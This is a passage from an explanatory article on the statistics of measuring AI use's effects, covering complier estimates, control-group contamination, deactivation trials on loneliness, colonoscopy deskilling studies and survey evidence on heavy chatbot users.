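A single trial can produce several "effects of use", depending on what the researchers divide the intention-to-treat effect by. Google and Fab AI report that completing the requested 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD. This is roughly the intention-to-treat effect of 0.258 SD divided by 0.69, the share of students who reached 12 hours, which gives about 0.37. The calculation assumes that a student who stopped at 11 hours gained nothing, so it probably overstates the benefit.

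The report also gives a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which would make 12 hours worth only 0.19 SD, half as much. This is the overall effect divided by the average number of hours, so it assumes that every hour helps equally. The report introduces the figure by stating that students benefited more the more they engaged, but the analysis doesn't test this. It only compares classes assigned to Gemini with classes that weren't, and a straight line fits any two points. If all the benefit came from the first five hours, the calculation would still produce 0.016 SD per hour.

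The Tennessee trial has the same problem. In its second year, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.084 SD, and students in the assigned grades spent 61% of their time in the remedial programme. Dividing the effect by that share gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Khan, the organisation's founder, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that this is the number he wants "to anchor on". It is a reasonable estimate for a student who stays in the programme all year, although Oreopoulos and Low note that a figure calculated this way is too high if students keep benefiting after they leave. Participation meant attending the sessions, whether or not a student ever messaged Khanmigo, so the estimate doesn't measure the effect of a year of AI tutoring.

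Dividing the effect by the number of chats instead gives 0.040 SD for each weekly chat. But assignment to the programme increased practice time, skills mastered and chats together, and a single random assignment can't separate their effects. Even if the exercises produced the entire gain, dividing by chats would still give a positive figure for each chat. Oreopoulos and Low therefore reject interpreting their figure as the effect of a chat.

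### Control groups that use AI anyway

*Contamination* occurs when people in the control group receive some of the exposure. Suppose AI help raises any student's score by 0.20 SD. In a trial of a new tutor, 80% of the treatment group use AI, but so do 50% of the control group, through ChatGPT at home. The groups differ in exposure by 30 percentage points, so the intention-to-treat effect is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD. A researcher who assumes the control group uses no AI will calculate a complier effect of 0.06 / 0.80 = 0.075 SD, less than half the true effect.

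With accurate records of everyone's AI use, the researcher could divide by 0.30 and recover 0.20 SD. That estimate would apply only to the 30% of students who use AI because of the trial, not to the keenest half, who would use it in either group. The calculation also treats the tutor and ChatGPT as the same exposure. If the tutor gives hints and ChatGPT gives answers, the trial partly compares two kinds of AI.

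Blocking a control group's access to the tool under study only partly limits their exposure to AI, because they may use other chatbots. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a four-week trial in English secondary schools, prevented control students from opening the relevant lessons on the tutoring platform. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a trial with students learning to write proofs, 59 of the 75 students with early access used the course's AI system, and none of the 78 with later access used it during that period. Compliance was high by this measure, but the system's logs don't record students' use of other chatbots.

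Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. If it helped only the 59 users, its average effect on them (the complier effect) was about 3.3 points (2.56 / 0.787). On a midterm without AI, the early-access group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If many control students were already getting help from ChatGPT, both figures could understate the effect of having AI compared with having none.

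Teachers can also expose the control group to the treatment. In Sierra Leone, many teachers taught both Gemini classes and control classes. Monitors found only two incidents of contamination, both involving a control student who sat in on a Gemini lesson. But in focus groups, 13 teachers described using Gemini to prepare lessons, and one said he did so almost every day. The researchers had told teachers not to use Gemini's output outside the designated lessons, but monitors usually stayed outside the classroom and could easily have missed teachers doing so. If control classes benefited from better-prepared lessons, the trial would have underestimated Gemini's total effect.

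Trials that ask regular users to stop face the reverse problem, because some of them carry on.

### Why not look only at the people who used it most?

Dropping participants who barely used a tool and comparing the rest with the control group undoes the randomisation. Suppose a tutor has no effect. In each group, half the students are motivated and would score 80 on the final test, and the other half would score 60, so both groups average 70. If only the motivated students use the tutor for more than five hours, these heavy users average 80, and the tutor appears to add 10 points. The control group contains equally motivated students, but the researcher can't identify them by usage because they never had the tutor.

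Oreopoulos and Low note that the largest reported effects of educational platforms often come from a small minority of people who chose to use them heavily. In their own data, students who chatted with Khanmigo more often also had slightly higher scores, but the association disappeared after adjusting for how many skills students had mastered. If chatting helped students master those skills, the adjustment would hide that benefit, just as adjusting for reliance can hide an effect of use.

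Selection can also make the most exposed people look worse. Students in Tennessee left the remedial programme when their scores rose far enough, so keeping only those still enrolled would remove many of the students it had helped most. When the researchers tried this, the remaining treatment students had starting scores 0.088 SD below the remaining control students, compared with a non-significant gap of 0.044 SD in the full sample. The estimated effect of the programme barely changed, but the two groups were no longer comparable. The main analysis therefore included everyone who had ever entered the programme, though about 40% of them had left by the final term.

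The same selection complicates the trial's evidence on cumulative exposure. Among students whom the researchers could follow for both years, those in the programme only in the second year gained 0.219 SD compared with students who were never in it, while those in it for both years were only 0.093 SD ahead. A second year may add less than the first, or the students who still needed remedial maths after a year of the programme may have been the ones it didn't help.

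Researchers can instead divide both groups by something they measured before the trial, as Velez and colleagues did with predicted mentions of UBI. They can then fairly compare likely heavy users in the treatment group with likely heavy users in the control group. A larger effect among likely heavy users still wouldn't prove that the additional use caused it, because people who use AI heavily may also respond to it differently.

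## What happens when regular users stop?

Trials that introduce people to AI are becoming harder to run as the number of people who have never used it shrinks. In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers instead recruit people who already use a technology and randomly assign some of them to stop for a time. This method is already common in research on social media. Zhao and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, used it in their trial of breaks from AI assistants, published in November 2026.

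### Two weeks without AI assistants

The 625 participants were Americans whose main assistant was ChatGPT. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI sites. Participants answered questionnaires before the break, four times during the two weeks and again two weeks later. On most days, they also reported how many people they had interacted with.

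The table compares the two-week group with the one-day group, after allowing for where each started.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 SD |
| Social support | +0.10 SD |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 SD |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 SD (not significant) |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 SD (not significant) |
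| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 SD |

A difference of 0.10 SD is small. The average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. Emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change detectably, but the trial can't rule out modest effects. At the follow-up, for example, the estimate for emotional state was 0.08 SD in favour of the longer break, with a 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, of about −0.07 to 0.22.

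Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges with other people, even when people don't use it for company. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. But only 7.7% of the two-week group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, while 42.3% described little or no change in their social lives. The gap between the groups in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, which would make sense if people need time to rebuild such habits.

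The larger difference at follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew after the break. Only 442 people answered that survey, the researchers analysed it differently, and the two estimates are well within each other's margin of error. It is also unclear how much people had gone back to using AI by then. The two-week group reported spending much less time on it than the one-day group (by 0.43 SD), but records from the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data showed no significant difference and were too variable to check the self-reports against. If the two-week group was still using less AI, the difference at follow-up partly reflects that continued lower use.

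### Could dropouts or chance explain it?

About 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for staying off AI probably contributed to the difference, since it was $80 for two weeks and $5.71 for one day. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were becoming less lonely, their absence would make the two-week break look better than it was.

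By a rough calculation, if the one-day group had kept as many people as the two-week group, the extra people would have made up about 13.5% of those who finished. To erase the difference of 0.10 SD, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.73 SD more than that of the others in their group (0.099 / 0.135), which is a lot for two weeks. But an extra fall of only 0.08 SD would have been enough to push the p-value above 0.05. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could easily explain why the effect was statistically significant.

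To account for dropout, the researchers' main analysis used the earlier answers of people who later left. They also ran an analysis that gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and the estimates were similar. Such weighting corrects only for differences the researchers measured, so it can't help if people left because of something that happened to them during the trial.

The control group's one-day break was also a precaution. If the control group had carried on as usual, its members would have known they were the comparison, and those who wanted to try a break might have quit in disappointment. Giving everyone a break makes the two groups' experiences more alike, but people can still tell which group they are in. Someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. The one-day break could also make the measured effect too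 small if even one day changes people's habits.

Among those who finished, 81% of the two-week group complied fully with the instruction to stop using AI, compared with 92% of the one-day group. The extension blocked sites only in Chrome, but it also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It couldn't detect someone using Gemini on a phone, and people had a reason not to mention it because $80 was at stake. Such use would probably make the effect of stopping look smaller. Dividing the effect by the share who complied would overcorrect, because a single message counted as a violation, even though someone who sent only one in 14 days had mostly stopped.

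Chance is harder to rule out. The researchers recruited enough participants to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. Repeated questionnaires made the estimate more precise than that target suggests, but its standard error, about 0.045 SD, is still large compared with the effect. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial with this precision would have only about a 20% chance of producing a significant result, and any significant estimate would be at least 0.088 SD, overstating the effect by at least three-quarters.

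Loneliness was also one of three main outcomes. The researchers had preregistered a separate prediction about it, so they did not correct for testing several outcomes. A strict correction for three tests would raise the p-value from 0.028 to 0.084. The finding is plausible, particularly since people also reported more contact with others, but it needs a larger replication.

The result also applies to a selected group. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, and 1,250 met all the criteria, which included accepting $40 a week to go without AI. People whose jobs would suffer badly without it would probably refuse. People strongly attached to a chatbot might also refuse, and stopping could matter most for them. OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the researchers say it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

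### Account age mattered and daily minutes didn't

The effect of stopping on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts (−0.109 SD, p = 0.021) but hardly varied with daily minutes (0.002 SD). This suggests that each minute with a chatbot did not displace the same amount of human contact. If it had, a person who gave up two hours a day should have gained eight times as much as one who gave up 15 minutes.

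The researchers balanced the two groups on account age and intensity of use before assigning the breaks. The comparison between a two-week and a one-day break is therefore fair among both long-standing and recent users. But people chose for themselves whether to open an account in 2023 or in 2026. Early users may have had jobs in which AI replaced more conversations with colleagues, or friends who were easier to reconnect with. Either difference would make a break more effective for them, regardless of how three years of using ChatGPT had affected them.

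The result for daily minutes is weak evidence that they don't matter, because people estimated their own minutes and errors in such estimates tend to hide a real relationship. Most people, by contrast, can probably say roughly when they opened an account. If both estimates are on the same scale, the two results differ by about 0.11 SD, with a standard error of roughly 0.065, so the difference isn't statistically significant.

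### Why stopping isn't the reverse of starting

If two weeks without AI lowers loneliness by 0.10 SD, taking up AI did not necessarily raise it by the same amount. The invented figures below show how the two effects could differ for a programmer.

| Stage | Tasks finished per week | Conversations with colleagues per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 10 | 20 |
| After two years with AI | 15 | 12 |
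| Two weeks after stopping | 8 | 15 |

When the programmer started using AI, they completed five more tasks and had eight fewer conversations. When they stopped, they completed seven fewer tasks but had only three more conversations. A researcher who saw only the last two rows and reversed the signs would overestimate AI's effect on the programmer's output and greatly underestimate its effect on their working relationships.

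Task performance falls below its original level here because the programmer is out of practice. Conversations recover only partly because habits have changed, and colleagues now ask a chatbot too. Someone who stops using AI while the people around them continue may still face deadlines that assume AI help.

Withdrawal can also distort the comparison. People used to a chatbot may feel frustrated or sad for a few days without it, unlike people who have never used one. If so, a short trial would make stopping look worse than it would be in the long run. Novelty could have the opposite effect if people find a fortnight without AI refreshing but would find a year without it a nuisance.

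In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, a mix of students and workers, to go without language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. Several were frustrated by how long things took. One postponed tasks until the study was over, and another gave up on organising information she would normally have handed to a chatbot. Participants also settled for lower quality. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails decided they didn't have to be perfect.

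Postponed work could make a short break look less disruptive than it is. In the Stanford trial, people without AI worked about as many hours as the others, but this doesn't establish whether the quality or quantity of their work changed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* (2026). Someone who puts off a difficult report for two weeks can work normal hours and have time for friends, but they couldn't put it off for a year.

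The diary study also suggests that people turn to each other when they don't have AI, although several participants found this uncomfortable. One feared being seen as a "finger princess" or "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could easily look up. But two participants found human help more useful than a chatbot's.

People who stop using AI can gain or lose time. In the Stanford trial, 9.2% of the written answers mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from devices. In the Korean study, an English teacher found that preparing materials took much longer, and she had to adjust her schedule or work overtime. Stopping probably saves time for people who chat with AI in the evening and adds work for people who have it do their paperwork.

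Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as signs that people had reorganised their work around AI, not that they had lost skills. The participants were less sure. All said AI had impeded their learning, and one called himself a developer "who can't even catch a bug". Neither view is well tested, because the study had no comparison group and didn't measure anyone's skills. The researchers also chose a small group of people who scored high on dependence. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, so some participants may have joined when it was easier to stop.

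### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Better evidence on skills comes from studies of workplaces where AI was available only some of the time. These are not deactivation experiments, and what people lost varies widely between them.

| Setting | What people lost | For how long | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clinics | AI that points out growths in the bowel | Some days, while they still had it on others | The same doctors before AI |
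| Norwegian clinics | A similar system | Months, after a period of using it | The same doctors before AI |
| Customer support | AI that suggests replies | Minutes to hours, without warning | The same workers before AI |

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI detection system in late 2021. The system marked suspicious spots on the screen, and it switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

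In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the following three months, on days when the AI was off, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large enough to matter for patients, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancer. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

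Although dates determined which patients had AI, this result compares an earlier period with a later one, and other things changed between them. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national screening programme for bowel cancer. The clinics used the spare capacity for people on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), suggests doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

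The patients may have differed too. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But the researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred, so they couldn't fully adjust for how likely each person was to have an adenoma.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In 20 earlier randomised trials, this kind of AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had managed without AI a few months before. Tired doctors or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Lost vigilance could too, but only if the doctors had become so inattentive that the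 AI couldn't make up for it.

Budzyń and colleagues offer a different explanation. If they are right, those earlier trials may have overstated how useful AI is, because doctors who use AI on some days search less carefully on the others, and the trial itself therefore makes the comparison group do worse. Ordinary contamination makes AI look less useful than it is.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, accept that performance fell but argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. A doctor who can count on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to remove. That would be harmless as long as the AI stays on, so they recommend regular practice with it off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues say that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials must establish whether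 the effect is genuine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, likewise concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

### When the AI is gone for good

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. It used a simpler measure, the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

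| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors searched less carefully because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect might fade once the AI is gone. If so, having AI on some days could be worse for unaided performance than losing it altogether.

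But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and the researchers suspect that some disliked using it. Removing a tool has little effect on people who gave it little attention. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but they reached the third phase nearly two years after joining the study, and ordinary practice in that time could have masked some loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Even for the experienced group, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

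A third study is consistent with the Norwegian one. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at a single centre for three years and found no decline in unaided detection after the centre began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, they could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

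### What workers kept during outages

When software fails, people lose access to AI without choosing to stop using it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies during live text chats, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Access to the assistant increased the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average.

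The system occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours. During these outages, workers handled chats faster than they had before they got the AI. If they had merely been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old pace, or below it if they had lost skills. The benefit grew with exposure. Workers who had an outage one month after getting the AI were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who had one after three months were clearly faster.

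The size of the effect is doubtful. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Losing the AI is unlikely to have made workers faster, so the outages probably coincided with easier chats. The researchers also had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, so some of the extra speed could have come from worse service.

During outages, workers who had often followed the AI's suggestions in their first month kept their gains, while those who had mostly ignored them showed no improvement. Here, greater reliance went with more learning, the reverse of the pattern in the fraction and coding experiments. This may be because a support worker who sends a suggested reply sees at once how the customer responds and will face a similar question within days, whereas a participant who copies the answer to a fraction problem learns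 little about how to solve the next one. However, workers chose how closely to follow the AI, and those who followed it more closely may have been keener to learn.

An outage also tests something different from a planned break, because it is too short for skills to return or for people to reorganise their work. The Korean student postponed tasks until she could use AI again, but a support worker cannot leave a customer waiting that long.

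## Do heavier users fare worse because they use AI more?

Deactivation experiments last days or weeks, so most evidence about long-term heavy use comes from surveys of people who chose how much to use AI. Several of these surveys link heavy use to depression or loneliness. But the links are mostly weak, they depend on how researchers define heavy use, and they could appear even if AI had no effect on anyone.

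### Depression among daily users

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an April and May 2025 survey of 20,847 people. They rated how often they used AI on a seven-step scale from "never" to "multiple times a day". More than half never used it, and 10.3% used it at least daily. They also answered nine questions about symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks, which gave a total score from 0 to 27, with an average of 6.4.

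After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and type of area, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62). People who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than those who never did (0.35 to 1.37). Scores had a standard deviation of 6.7, so these differences are only 0.16 and 0.13 standard deviations.

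The most frequent users did not have the highest depression scores, which is evidence against the idea that each additional use makes people more depressed. But the survey can't rule out a modest rise. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, people who used AI several times a day could score anywhere from about one point lower to about half a point higher than daily users. The scale also measures how often people use AI, not how long they spend on it.

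Perlis and colleagues also asked whether people used AI for personal purposes, work or school. Only personal use was associated with more symptoms, by 0.31 points (0.10 to 0.52). Private conversations may be worse for people than work tasks. Depression could also lead people to use AI, and that should show up mainly in personal use, because people choose it more freely than use at work, where an employer may decide.

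The association was clear among people aged 25 to 44 and 45 to 64, but not among younger or older adults. The researchers write in their abstract that it held particularly among younger users, yet the largest estimate (1.38 points) was for ages 45 to 64. Adjusting for social media use made little difference, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from heavy social media users also using more AI. However, the researchers couldn't account for existing psychiatric diagnoses. They write that their results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI.

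### Other definitions of a heavy user

Phang and colleagues compared power users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, selected by number of messages, with a random sample of the feature's users. Survey answers from 1,743 power users and 2,333 others differed only slightly. Power users were a little more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did, and to find changes in its voice or personality distressing.

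The two groups' conversations differed more. A language model checked the conversations for "affective cues", signs of emotional involvement such as pet names or requests for support, and detected some of them more than twice as often among power users. Long conversations give the model more chances to detect a cue, so conversation length may explain some of the difference. Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never showed any given cue, while a few showed it in over half of their conversations.

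OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that averages can hide effects on a small group of users. If heavy use lowered well-being by 0.5 SD in 2% of users and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01 SD.

Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. For most people with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional cues stayed flat or fell, though it rose for a minority. This is only weak evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes people more emotionally involved, because people entered the study on an unusually busy day, when their involvement may also have peaked.

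Among Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being in the 11.8% who used chatbots mainly for companionship, and the gap between them and other users was wider at higher intensity of use. The gap widened because well-being among the other users was 0.30 higher for each additional unit of intensity. Among companionship users, the difference per unit was only 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, so intense users were about as well off as light ones. The coefficients therefore don't show that companionship becomes more harmful as the dose rises.

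Even this pattern appeared in only one of three analyses. It was absent when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, and not statistically significant when they used chat histories. How long people had been users had no clear association with well-being in any of the three. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and people with few friends may seek out AI companions because they are already lonely. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) nonetheless presents the study as a sign that AI relationships may reinforce loneliness.

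Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* and measured heavy use in four ways. They used a questionnaire to identify people with an elevated risk of psychosis. A score showing elevated risk is a reason for a clinical assessment, not a diagnosis. The table covers the 846 respondents who had used generative AI.

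| Type of heavy use | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 (1.71 to 3.83) |
| Used one on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 (1.25 to 2.32) |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 (1.36 to 3.25) |
| Typically spends over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (0.84 to 2.08) |

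Buck and Maheux's abstract lists using chatbots for more than 30 minutes a day among the significant differences. However, the question was about minutes per session, and the difference wasn't significant. Only 95 people reported sessions that long, so the data are still compatible with a doubling of the odds.

People at elevated risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried AI. Their risk scores correlated most strongly with using it for emotional support (0.33), but also with using it to automate tasks (0.15). Earlier research linked psychosis risk to problematic use of other digital media, so some of this pattern may not be specific to AI.

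Surveys of AI companionship also disagree about loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, although problematic use was a factor. More use could still increase loneliness indirectly if it leads to problematic use, and that leads to loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that, in a sample from Guangzhou, people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than people who didn't. Among the users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after adjustment for how often they used it.

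### Following the same people for a year

A single survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, people reported how often they had used chatbots socially over the past four months, for example for companionship or advice on life decisions. They also reported how emotionally isolated they had felt, and answered broader questions about social connection. At any one time, 26% to 30% of people used chatbots socially.

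| | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Did it predict chatbot use four months later? | Yes, isolated people went on to use chatbots more | Yes, less connected people went on to use chatbots more |
| Did chatbot use predict it four months later? | Yes, more use predicted more isolation | No significant change |

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence for the reverse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbots affect people's feelings of isolation more than their self-image, which is more stable. That is plausible, but a single question is usually noisier than a longer scale, and the researchers stress that their analyses were exploratory. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, so dropout could also have affected the results.

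Researchers can use repeated surveys to test whether heavy users are lonelier than light users and, separately, whether a person becomes lonelier when their own use rises. The answers can be opposite, as in this invented example.

| | Hours of use a week | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa, January | 1 | 22 |
| Rosa, May | 2 | 21 |
| Rosa, September | 3 | 20 |
| Sam, January | 5 | 42 |
| Sam, May | 6 | 41 |
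| Sam, September | 7 | 40 |

On average, Sam uses AI for four more hours a week than Rosa and is 20 points lonelier, or five points per hour. But each of them is one point less lonely for every hour they add. To separate the two patterns, researchers split each measurement into the person's own average and the deviation from it:

xᵢₜ = x̄ᵢ + (xᵢₜ − x̄ᵢ)

Here xᵢₜ is person i's use at time t, and x̄ᵢ is their average use over all the surveys. Comparing people's averages shows whether heavier users are lonelier than lighter users. Relating each person's deviations from their average use to their deviations from their average loneliness shows whether they are lonelier when they use AI more than usual.

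The within-person comparison controls for anything that stays constant, such as a difficult childhood or a shy temperament, but not for things that change, such as an illness that leaves someone both housebound and lonely. Folk and Dunn asked about several major life events. Breakups were followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and social connection.

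The two comparisons can be hard to separate with only a few surveys. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a three-wave study in which support from chatbots predicted lower loneliness but also more social anxiety, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The statistical model that would have separated changes within students from stable differences between them did not converge, meaning the software found no usable solution. The results may therefore partly reflect that some students are always more anxious than others.

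Experiments give more direct evidence about whether chatbot use can cause loneliness. According to Fortune (2026), researchers in the CESifo economics network had half of 12,365 French adults hold personal conversations with chatbots over 28 days, while the other half carried on as normal. They found that talking to chatbots may leave people lonelier. The experiment compared having such conversations with not having them, so it doesn't show whether an hour a day is worse than ten minutes.

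The answer also depends on what chatbot use replaces. The Association for Psychological Science describes another experiment by Dunn's team, which randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and talking to the chatbot helped no more than writing in a journal. A chatbot could therefore look harmful in a study of people who would otherwise have seen a friend, but not in a study of people who would have spent the evening alone.

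### Do people get better at using AI?

Long-term use could also bring benefits. Anthropic (2026) compared conversations with its model Claude from one week of February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same kind of task, and about 4 points after the company also adjusted for country, purpose and choice of model.

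Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but the data can't establish this. Claude judged which conversations were successful, early users may have been more skilled from the start, and the comparison leaves out people who gave up. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 60%, and nobody improves. If the less successful half quit within six months, the average success rate still rises from 70% to 80%.

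Surveys of technical workers show a similar association. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains. But in METR's trial in early 2025, software developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The most enthusiastic users may both use AI more and overestimate its benefits more.

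METR's developer trials avoid the problem of self-assessment by randomly deciding whether a developer may use AI for each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) reports on a later trial that began in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for ten developers from the original trial (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for 47 new developers (interval 15% less to 9% more).

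The returning developers may have improved with experience, but the trials randomised access to AI, not how long developers had used it. AI tools also improved between the trials, and the tasks changed. In a survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR believes the later results therefore understate how much AI speeds developers up, and calls them an unreliable signal.

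In METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. Someone who used AI throughout 2026 could therefore have become much faster just by switching to a newer model, without learning anything.

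### A smooth gradient with no effect behind it

An outcome can get steadily worse as use increases even when the use isn't responsible. In the invented example below, a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, but lonelier people tend to use it more. The example includes 600 people at each of three levels of loneliness.

| Loneliness score | 0 min a day | 15 min | 30 min | 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
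| 20 | 300 people | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| 40 | 150 people | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 60 | 50 people | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| **Average score** | **30** | **37.5** | **42.5** | **50** |

Average loneliness rises with each step up in chatbot use, from 30 among non-users to 50 among people who use the chatbot for an hour. But the chatbot use isn't causing the loneliness, and nobody's loneliness would change if everyone stopped using it. A larger sample would measure the pattern more precisely, but it wouldn't make the pattern causal.

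Reverse causation can also produce a curve that levels off. If people at every level of loneliness were as likely to choose 60 minutes as 30, those two groups would have the same average score. The survey by Perlis and colleagues found no rise between its top two groups, which therefore has several possible explanations, including a harm that stops increasing beyond a certain amount of use.

In 1965, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. One was a "biological gradient", such as the rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes people smoked each day. He thought this gradient made the case against smoking much stronger, but he didn't treat any of the nine considerations as necessary or sufficient.

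A gradient is strong evidence only if it would be unlikely without a causal effect. Lung cancer can't make someone have smoked for the previous 20 years, and any hidden cause would have to track the number of cigarettes closely. Loneliness, by contrast, can easily affect how long someone talks to a chatbot each evening. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after seeing the gradient = odds before × P(gradient if AI causes harm) / P(gradient if it doesn't)

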